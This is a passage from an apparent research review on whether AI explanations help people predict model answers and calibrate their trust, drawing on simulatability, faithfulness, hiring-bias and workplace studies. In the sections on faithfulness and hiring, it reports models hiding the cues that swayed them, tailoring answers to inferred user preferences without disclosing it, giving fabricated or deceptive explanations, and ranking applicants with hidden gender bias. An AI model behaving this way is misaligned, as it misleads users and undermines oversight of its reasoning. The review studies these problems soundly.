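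Chains of thought did no better than post-hoc explanations. With the weaker judge, accuracy rose by an average of 0.302 with a chain of thought and 0.315 with a post-hoc explanation. With the stronger judge, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had also found that the two differed in precision by only about one point.

Gains of 30 percentage points depend heavily on the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction. In one typical comparison, the weaker judge guessed on 57% of follow-ups without GPT-4's chain of thought and 91% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had flipped a coin instead of declining to guess, its overall accuracy would have been about 69% without the chain of thought and 85% with it, a gain of 16 points instead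 of 33.

The human participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, and they had to guess every time. They predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Their figures support this only weakly, but show much more clearly that people felt better able to predict it. The explanations always came in the second round, so part of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

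Participants' comments suggest that explanations can help when the follow-up directly involves a criterion from the explanation. People struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Some details also misled people. For example, one participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred how it would judge police officers.

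People found it especially hard to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that reversed an assumption behind its first answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, partly because they were the wrong shape and weight. The follow-up question was whether they could if someone modified them to match standard pins. On questions of this type, people predicted correctly 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. GPT-4 evidently often failed to respond to the new condition as people expected, and its explanations did little to help them anticipate this.

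### When a chain of thought predicts better

In a later comparison by the same researchers, chain of thought had a large advantage. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small open models questions about short passages, then used another question about the same passage as the follow-up. GPT-5 mini predicted the models' follow-up answers. Besides the models' own explanations, it received descriptions of the text that had most influenced each answer, which the researchers identified by altering parts of the passage.

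The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of answers that the predictor matched exactly.

| Type of explanation | Gain across the three models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
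| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Llama 3's chains of thought raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama 3.

One of the published examples shows how this can happen. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included the observation that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which nearly answers the question. A predictor who reads this learns that the passage doesn't contain the answer, which any competent model is likely to notice too.

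This may also explain why chain of thought had no such advantage on the yes-or-no questions. Those questions did not share a passage, so reasoning about one was less likely to contain the answer to another. Only the model-specific part of the gain helps someone learn how a particular system behaves, and that part was much smaller than the gain shown in the table.

### Open-ended answers

Prediction is harder when the output is a paragraph instead of a choice between two answers, since nobody could guess the exact wording. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's response to a similar input. For example, if a news summary should include the key event and a quotation according to a model's explanation, the model's summary of another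 article should include both.

In the human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, 81% of the points appeared in new summaries with chain-of-thought explanations and 89% with post-hoc ones. For medical suggestions, the figures were 51% and 59%, even though the new patient's question contained every relevant detail from the explanation.

The high scores for summaries are limited evidence that explanations help, because almost any good summary includes the key event and a reader could predict that without an explanation. The medical scores are a more useful warning because one added detail, such as a new caffeine supplement in a question about chest pain, can change the advice. They are less certain, however, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of the summary explanations.

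Explanations of strange or mistaken behaviour may be even less useful, though this is where someone trying to learn a system's weaknesses would most need help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined such behaviour on open-ended prompts. Explanations by two Qwen models, one of them very large, did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found positive results on structured records.

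The researchers also trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the prediction test itself to train models. An explanation trained in this way might still help a model predictor more than a human reader.

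### Most of the predictors are models

Models can serve as observers and read thousands of explanations cheaply, but they may not use explanations as people do. In Chen, Zhong and colleagues' work, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but those annotators had passed a qualifying exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implied. Hong and Roth's volunteers had more freedom, and the model judge matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

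A model can also predict well without using the explanation. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), model predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets without seeing an explanation or any of the studied model's answers. They seem to have relied mainly on their own knowledge of the task. Measuring the gain over a baseline, as Mayne and colleagues do, prevents this knowledge from counting in the explanation's favour. But if the gain is small, researchers can't tell whether the explanation contained little information or the predictor ignored it.

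Even the tests with people make learning easier than it is in ordinary use, because the observer can see the explanation while predicting the next answer and the follow-up is deliberately similar to the original. Someone who uses a system at work has to notice that a new case resembles an old one and remember what they concluded from it. Hong and Roth's participants improved by two points without having to do either.

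### Knowing what a model will say and knowing whether it is right

The other gap would remain even if every observer were human, because someone can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is correct.

Suppose a person has to decide in advance which two-choice questions to give to a model. She predicts its answer correctly with probability s and knows the true answer with probability p_H, and her mistakes about the two are independent. She expects the model to fail whenever the answer she predicts differs from the one she thinks is true. Her expectation is correct if she is right about both answers or wrong about both, which has the probability

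s · p_H + (1 − s) · (1 − p_H).

If explanations raise s from 70% to 80% and p_H is 75%, her accuracy at foreseeing whether the model will be right rises only half as much, from 60% to 65%. If p_H is 50%, predicting the model's answers better doesn't help her foresee its errors.

A model's explanations can help predict its answers even when many of those answers are wrong. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain of all 18 models but answered only 52.6% of questions correctly, on average, across the six topics with known answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues compared two tasks and found that precision was higher on the one where the models were less accurate.

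Mayne and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence in every answer as high, medium or low, and these ratings were no better a guide to accuracy.

| Model's stated confidence | Follow-up predicted correctly, without explanation | Follow-up predicted correctly, with explanation | Model's own answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67.4% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 68.6% | 78.8% | 58.1% |
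| Low | 59.4% | 63.9% | 67.8% |

Explanations helped predictors most when the models were highly confident, but the models' confident answers were no more likely to be right. The models rarely rated their confidence "low", and probably did so on an unusual set of questions, so the higher accuracy in the "low" row may not mean much. Still, finding the confident answers easy to predict would not be a good reason to trust them.

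Better predictions of a model's answers can still help a person who knows the task. If a model does treat all birds as able to fly, a single explanation that shows this lets her foresee its mistakes about penguins and ostriches.

Researchers could test this directly by asking observers whether the model's next answer will be right, instead of what it will be. Mayne and colleagues' data would suit this test because correct answers are available for six of the seven topics.

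## Whether unfaithful chains of thought harm one function more than the other

An explanation can help people predict a model's other answers even if it omits the cause of the answer it explains. Faithfulness tests check directly for that cause and often find chains of thought that omit it. If faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision, as Fok and Weld argue, such omissions should mainly harm calibration. This conclusion holds when the reader can check the answer, but it has important exceptions.

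### Planting a cause and looking for it

Researchers can't simply read off why a language model gave an answer, so they plant a reason of their own. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes a_u for the answer without the hint, a_h for the answer with it, and h for the hinted option. The test keeps only the questions for which

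a_u ≠ h and a_h = h,

and the score is the share of these in which the explanation gives the hint as a reason.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this kind of test. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed the chain of thought instead of the question. In one problem, 30% of the people in an invented country own a TV, and 24% of those TV owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the wrong figure and got 6%. That wasn't one of the answer options, so it chose 4.67%.

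The model clearly used its reasoning there, but not always. The chain of thought changed the answer to more than 60% of algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in three school science sets. Larger models generally depended on it less. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out that this kind of test measures dependence, which is only a stand-in for faithfulness. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down will score badly even if its written reasoning is accurate.

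Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, also omit hints that influenced their answers. Young reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain isn't necessarily complete.

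Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend partly on what researchers count as mentioning a hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so users who read only the answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also shorter and leave out much else.

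The newest tests put the cue where an AI agent might come across it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models contested questions along with a cue about the user's views. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and it either stated the user's preference or implied it through material such as emails or browsing history.

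The researchers counted how many of the answers that matched the user's preference came with a chain of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this less often when the cue came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

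Between 43% and 58% of answers in this test matched the cue, depending on where and how it appeared. Each question had two sides, so some answers would have matched by coincidence, and in those cases not acknowledging the cue isn't an omission. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but they couldn't remove it.

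### What a missing hint means

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will stop working as models improve. The tests can use only the questions on which a hint changes the answer, and a better model is harder to mislead. If hints changed two answers out of 500, a score of 50% would mean that one explanation had mentioned its hint. They call this the *vanishing signal problem*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

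The signal has not vanished yet, since Young found more than 10,000 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The objection is strongest for exam questions, where a capable model has good reason to ignore a wrong hint. Cues about a user's opinions may remain useful for longer, because even a more capable model can't settle questions such as whether a county should take in refugees.

An explanation that leaves out the hint may also be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. In their main experiments with three fairly small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. For some models, a different test showed that more than half of those chains contained at least one step that mattered to the answer.

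They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts on about 90% of questions. The other two did so on fewer than 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting.

The 90% figure suggests that the model could have mentioned the hint, but it is little help to someone who reads a single chain. If each attempt had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 90% of the time, but a reader who saw only one would find no mention about 87% of the time. She would draw the same wrong conclusion whether researchers called that chain incomplete or unfaithful.

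How complete a chain of thought needs to be depends on what the reader wants to know. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that most safety analyses don't need full faithfulness. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for hard problems, and its experiments suggest that the chain may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. A developer may therefore find signs of a complicated plan there. But a model doesn't need a scratchpad to adopt a user's suggestion, so the chain may not show the user when this has happened.

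### Four combinations of faithfulness and verifiability

The table gives an example of each way in which faithfulness and verifiability can combine.

| Explanation | Example | Effect on the current decision | Effect on later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and checkable | A contract system writes out the count of days it used | The reviewer can catch a misread date | She can learn to check dates if the mistake recurs |
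| Faithful, not checkable | A lending system truthfully says it predicted default because the borrower had just changed jobs | The lender can't verify the forecast | She can learn how it treats people in new jobs and see whether they repay |
| Unfaithful but checkable | A model adopts a user's suggested answer, then writes a valid proof | The user can confirm the answer | She may believe that the model would have rejected a wrong suggestion |
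| Unfaithful, not checkable | A model ranks a job applicant low because of her name but cites her communication skills | The manager can't tell whether the ranking is sound | He learns a false rule about what the model looks for |

A valid proof is the clearest case of an explanation that helps correct an answer but may harm calibration. Suppose a student asks whether 1,001 is prime and adds that her teacher thinks it isn't. The model adopts the teacher's answer and writes that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. The student can multiply the three numbers and be certain the answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it.

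But she may also conclude that the model looks for factors before it answers, and that it would contradict a mistaken teacher. Later she asks about 1,009, and again says that her teacher thinks it isn't prime. It is prime, but the model agrees with the teacher and gives factors. She would catch the error by multiplying them, but she won't do that if the first answer convinced her that she no longer needs to check.

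A user who misses a lesson of this kind can end up with less accurate answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on its own but adopts the user's suggestion on half of all questions, and those suggestions are right 60% of the time. Its accuracy when she offers suggestions is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. If she knew that her suggestions lowered its accuracy, she could stop making them and gain 15 percentage points. Outcome feedback would show her the 75%, but not that her suggestions were the cause.

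*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a training method that leaves a model open to hints but keeps their influence visible in its chain of thought. A model trained this way could still follow the teacher's view when the student mentions it, but she would have a chance to notice this and leave the teacher out of her next question.

### Three objections

The examples suggest that faithfulness matters mainly for calibration. But an explanation that misses the real cause may still help someone predict what a model will do. In Mayne and colleagues' prediction tests, explanations from other models also improved predictions of a model's behavior, though consistently less than the model's own explanations did.

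A substitute reason helps people predict a system's behavior as long as it coincides with the real one. Suppose the contract system flags every contract from one supplier because of the supplier's name, but gives the long notice period as the reason. If only that supplier uses long notice periods, the reviewer will predict the flags perfectly. When another supplier adopts a long notice period, she will wrongly expect a flag. GPT-5.2's explanation of the traffic dilemma failed in the same way when the follow-up swapped the sexes. An unfaithful explanation may therefore do little harm on familiar cases but mislead people badly on new ones.

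Another objection is that even a faithful explanation of one case may not apply to the next. The contract system may have misread a date because of a stain on the scan. The reviewer would learn nothing about clean scans from a faithful account of this error.

A user can't assume that a system whose explanation was faithful once will be equally faithful in other situations. Lanham and colleagues' model relied on its reasoning far more for algebra than for school science, and the models that Gema and colleagues tested were more likely to disclose preferences in a user's message than those in a tool's output. So faithfulness isn't enough for good calibration. This doesn't undermine the narrower claim that an unfaithful explanation harms calibration more than correction.

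The most serious objection concerns decisions in which the reader can't check the answer and treats the stated reasons as evidence. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment were in this position, and they accepted more answers when they saw a chain of thought. An unfaithful chain could mislead such readers. For example, a hypothetical model might work out 80 of 100 answers from the question and get 72 of those right, but take the other 20 from hints and get only ten right.

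If the model's chains of thought mentioned every hint it used, a reader could set those 20 answers aside and expect 90% of the other 80 to be right. If they mentioned only a quarter of the hints, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, 95 answers would seem to come from the question alone. The reader would still expect 90% of them to be right, but only about 84% would be. If the chains mentioned 90% of the hints, the actual figure would be 89%.

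Readers also can't assume that false reasons will sound weaker than true ones. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

Faithfulness can matter even when the reader can verify every stated reason, because an unstated reason could make the decision improper. Suppose a hiring system ranks one applicant above another and cites her five years of experience. The manager can confirm the five years, but he can't tell from the explanation whether the system would have scored the same résumé differently under a man's name.

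*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports such an influence in a test of ten language models on real, anonymized résumés. Seven showed a statistically significant bias against men in at least one industry, and the bias changed little when the researchers altered the résumés' content. People may not correct for such bias. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI systems that favoured particular races. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the participants followed even moderately biased systems up to 90% of the time.

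These results show that sex and race can influence hiring advice, but not how often explanations conceal that influence. A more direct way to detect the influence is to compare the scores of résumés that are identical except for the name, as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The paper notes that New York City requires bias audits for automated hiring tools.

The claim that faithfulness matters mainly for calibration therefore holds only if the reader can check the answer and the decision requires nothing more than a correct answer. Solving a maze meets both conditions, but a hiring decision usually meets neither.

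### Experiments that varied faithfulness

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more faithful explanations help people learn how an AI decides. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would sort jagged curves into two classes. The AI's choice depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap supposedly marked that stretch, but the researchers shifted it partly out of place for three of the four groups. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more without it.

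| Overlap between the heatmap and the stretch the AI used | AI's choice predicted correctly | Participants who named the right rule | Participants who said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing would have given 50%. People with fully faithful heatmaps did clearly better than those in the 70% and 55% groups, but the comparison with the 85% group was inconclusive. In the two groups with the least faithful heatmaps, people learned almost nothing, yet well over a third said they understood how the AI worked.

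The results are also relevant to the first two objections. Faithful heatmaps didn't ensure learning, since 28 of the 51 people who saw them predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Of the 23 who did better, nine named the wrong rule and two named none. Some people may therefore predict well from a mistaken idea of what the AI is doing, though these 11 may instead have understood the rule without being able to put it into words.

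This is the best evidence that unfaithful explanations impair the learning that calibration depends on, but it does not show an effect on reliance. The heatmaps stayed on screen throughout, and the simulated AI never made a mistake, so participants had no error boundary to learn.

An older experiment did measure reliance. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed responses from 286 people who judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted the words that had driven its decision, random words, or nothing.

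Accuracy affected trust more than faithfulness did. On average, people trusted every version of a more accurate classifier more than any version of a less accurate one. Faithfulness mattered most for the classifier with 76% accuracy, whose average trust rating was 2.6 with faithful highlights or none and 2.2 with random highlights. But random highlights also look senseless, so people may have reacted to that rather than to their unfaithfulness.

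Faithful highlights didn't protect people from the classifier's errors. When the 97%-accurate classifier was wrong, people who had been right switched to its wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. These rates are rough because each person saw only one such mistake and each group had only about 30 people. With the 76%-accurate classifier, the three rates were almost equal, at 11% to 13%.

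In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested false explanations that were fluent enough to seem plausible. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who wanted help with headlines. Some of the language model's responses came with explanations that the researchers had told it to make up. People trusted these responses as much as the others when rating them one at a time, but ranked them lower when comparing responses side by side.

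Chatbot users usually see one response at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to ordinary use. But Sharma and colleagues didn't verify that the other explanations were faithful, and a headline has no single right answer. They also measured trust only by asking people about it.

None of these three experiments measured later reliance, meaning whether people accepted the right answers from the same system after the explanations were removed. Papenmeier and colleagues left the study of how trust develops over time to future research.

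*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) came closer by testing people after they had stopped working with an AI. Participants identified architectural styles with help from an AI that gave written explanations, some of them incorrect. Baer and colleagues report that the incorrect explanations made people less accurate both with the AI's help and later, when they did the task alone. The later test measured what people had learned about architecture, not whether they had learned when to trust the AI.

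## Evidence from people using AI systems in their work

At work, people often use the same AI system for months, decide for themselves which answers to check, and may lose money or harm a patient if they miss an error. Few experiments reproduce these conditions. As de Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, most research on AI-assisted decisions covers single sessions and can't show whether the effects last.

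Observations of people at work are hard to interpret because many things change at once. Suppose the contract reviewer checks half as many answers after a year as she did at first. She may have learned where the system is reliable, either from its explanations or from how its answers turned out. The system may also have improved, or she may just be busier. Averages across users can also mislead. If colleagues who distrust the system stop using it, average trust among the remaining users will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

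### A week of earnings forecasts

Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied gig drivers, who work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash and can't be sure what an hour's work will pay. They gave 51 drivers a tool that estimated earnings for each hour from past data and recommended when to work. The drivers were meant to use it for seven days within a two-week period, but only 33 completed all seven. At the end of each day, drivers compared their earnings with the estimate, rated their trust in the tool, and said how much they would rely on it the next day.

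The tool showed its uncertainty differently to each of four groups. When it gave a range, it showed a pessimistic and an optimistic figure alongside the average. The cautious wording described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

| Estimate shown above the schedule | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Reliance score after a disappointing day (0 to 1) |
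|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 0.60 |
| Weekly range | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Weekly range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 0.59 |

Drivers who saw the plain range trusted the tool more than those who saw the weekly average (p = .028), although none of them had yet seen how accurate it was. The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust. By the end of the week, the two groups' trust was about the same.

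Drivers who saw daily averages or cautious wording had higher reliance scores than those who saw the weekly average (p = .037 and .041), even though they reported the lowest trust during the week. But the score counts a missed survey on the next day as a decision not to rely on the tool, and fewer drivers dropped out of these two groups, so the result may mostly reflect who stayed in the study. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues also suggest that some drivers in the other groups may have left instead of reporting lower trust.

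On the first day, trust was also about 0.4 points higher among drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference shrank by about 0.12 points a day and had almost vanished by the fourth day. Drivers may have learned not to judge the tool by a single day, or those it disappointed may have left.

In interviews with seven of the drivers, one said he ignored the schedule during hours when he thought the tool's estimates were too low. He had a simple model of when the tool was competent, though nobody checked whether it was correct. Two drivers wrongly believed that the estimates left out tips and bonuses. Someone with this belief will compare the estimate with the wrong total every day, so more feedback won't correct their view of the tool. A one-line explanation of what the estimates included could have corrected the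 misunderstanding.

### Explanations and track records in hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous condition in which inflammation throughout the body damages the organs. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at an American hospital that had used TREWS, a sepsis warning system, for at least six months.

These clinicians didn't think that understanding why TREWS had flagged a particular patient would change their decisions. Most couldn't say how it differed from the simpler alert it had replaced, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits. The clinicians trusted TREWS because they had watched how it behaved with different patients, colleagues had recommended it, or they had read how researchers had validated it. TREWS could show which factors had mattered most, but they had little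 time to explore this.

TREWS's track record therefore seems to have mattered more than its explanations, but doctors could also check its alerts easily without an explanation. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. A doctor could then examine the patient, which was a better way to catch a wrong alert than reading a list of the factors behind it.

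Clinicians could also trust TREWS without accepting all its alerts. In two years of data from five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Their trust was closer to a belief that an alert was worth a bedside visit. The interviews didn't test whether clinicians could predict which alerts would be false, but some had a sense of the system's limits. One emergency doctor said TREWS "can't help you with what it can't see", such as how ill a patient looks.

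*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study of another sepsis system, also quotes a clinician who linked trust to seeing the system identify septic patients. Clinicians who had not yet used such a system were more interested in explanations, and in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* they asked which factors would go into the predictions. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites a study by Diprose and colleagues in which physicians trusted a system more when they could understand and explain its logic.

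People may want explanations most before they have seen how well a system performs. However, these studies involved different clinicians and systems, and none followed the same people from before deployment through long-term use. Experience may also not fully replace transparency. De Jong describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system despite knowing its flaws. Their long-term trust depended on transparency and consistency as well as performance.

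*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools that gave no reasons for their results and were hard to check. The tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgement, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They did so by working out how each result related to their own knowledge, which took a lot of time they could hardly spare. Those who diagnosed breast cancer or assessed bone age either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much thought.

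An explanation might have saved the lung radiologists some of this work, as the theory of verifiability would predict. But the three departments used different tools for different tasks, so Lebovitz and colleagues can't show that explanations would have led the other two to engage with the AI. Experience with TREWS suggests that busy clinicians may not read explanations.

### What chatbot users check

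In the online survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of chatbot users said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Yet some of those who said they always verified answers also said they relied on the chatbot's summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues don't report how many people gave these conflicting answers, but the conflict is a good reason not to treat 38% as the share of users who actually verify every answer. People may not think a summary needs checking, although a chatbot can omit things or add things that aren't in the original.

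About two thirds of users said they had come across false but plausible output. Asked how such output had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a considerable loss. At least two people seem to have lost trust only during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. One of them had already used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, so using a system a lot evidently doesn't guarantee that people will notice its errors.

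Some participants checked an answer only if it seemed wrong, which saves effort but makes the system seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and only five of the 20 wrong ones look odd. A user who checks only those five will conclude that the chatbot is right 95% of the time. If she checked 20 answers at random, she would find about four errors, three of them in answers that had looked fine.

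Explanations could help people notice errors that otherwise look plausible. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, but a user notices only five of the 20 errors and so estimates its accuracy at 95%. If explanations helped her notice ten more errors, she could correct those answers, and her estimate would fall to 85%, closer to the true 80%. When nobody tells people the right answers, the errors they catch are their main source of feedback, so an explanation that helps them correct answers can also help them judge how accurate the system is.

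### Watching agents work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it. Users can often follow its reasoning and actions as it works. In the Google DeepMind study *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped an agent after noticing it was looking in the wrong folder.

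Usually, though, they found the text hard to follow and felt that watching it was a waste of time. One interviewee without a technical background couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." Although the record showed every step, this person couldn't use it to correct the agent or learn where it fails.

The researchers then built a side panel called Sidecar, which picked out decisions the agent had made without instructions and suggested ideas to explore. Sixteen people each did one task with it and one without. They spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Sidecar also helped them notice what they had left unspecified in their requests, but it increased their mental workload. Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught more of the agent's errors or used the agent more wisely afterwards.

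Other research suggests that users do most of their checking after the agent has finished. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers did little live monitoring of coding agents and relied more on later review. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that software developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but objected to its output in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that users who review an agent's actions may still be unable to anticipate what it will do next.

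### How supervision changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported how people supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

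Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures don't establish that these users interrupt mainly when the agent is making a mistake, which would show good calibration. Users who no longer approve each action can't refuse one at an approval prompt, so they have to interrupt more often even if their judgement hasn't improved. In a sample of interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive.

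People who reach 750 sessions are also those who found the agent useful enough to keep using it. The agent was also changing. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

Later figures suggest that experience can also make people careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Some difference is reasonable, since most actions are harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early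 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to have an automatic check, rather than the user, review actions. Still, the decline within a session fits Jones and colleagues' finding that an assistant's good record made people easier to mislead.

### Whether users find out which answers were wrong

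In the laboratory, people learned to judge a system's reliability when they received outcome feedback. The gig drivers received this feedback every day, but they never learned what they would have earned in the hours they didn't work, so they couldn't fully judge whether the tool had recommended the best hours. The sepsis clinicians could often judge an alert by examining the patient. Chatbot users had to look for feedback themselves.

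People learn when to trust an AI much more slowly if they rarely find out whether its answers were right. In the earlier example, ten type B cases with known results were usually enough to show that the AI was weak on that type. Type B made up 30% of cases, so a person who learned every result would need about 33 cases to see ten of type B. If she learned only one result in ten, she would need about 333 cases, and the developer might update the system before then.

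Programmers find some errors quickly because the code crashes when they run it, but a security flaw may cause no visible problem for months. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users who let the agent write almost all the code kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% for those who shared the writing. Yet their code introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line. The researchers can't tell whether these users kept more code because it suited their needs better or because they examined it less, but the flaws are a reason to suspect that they examined it less.

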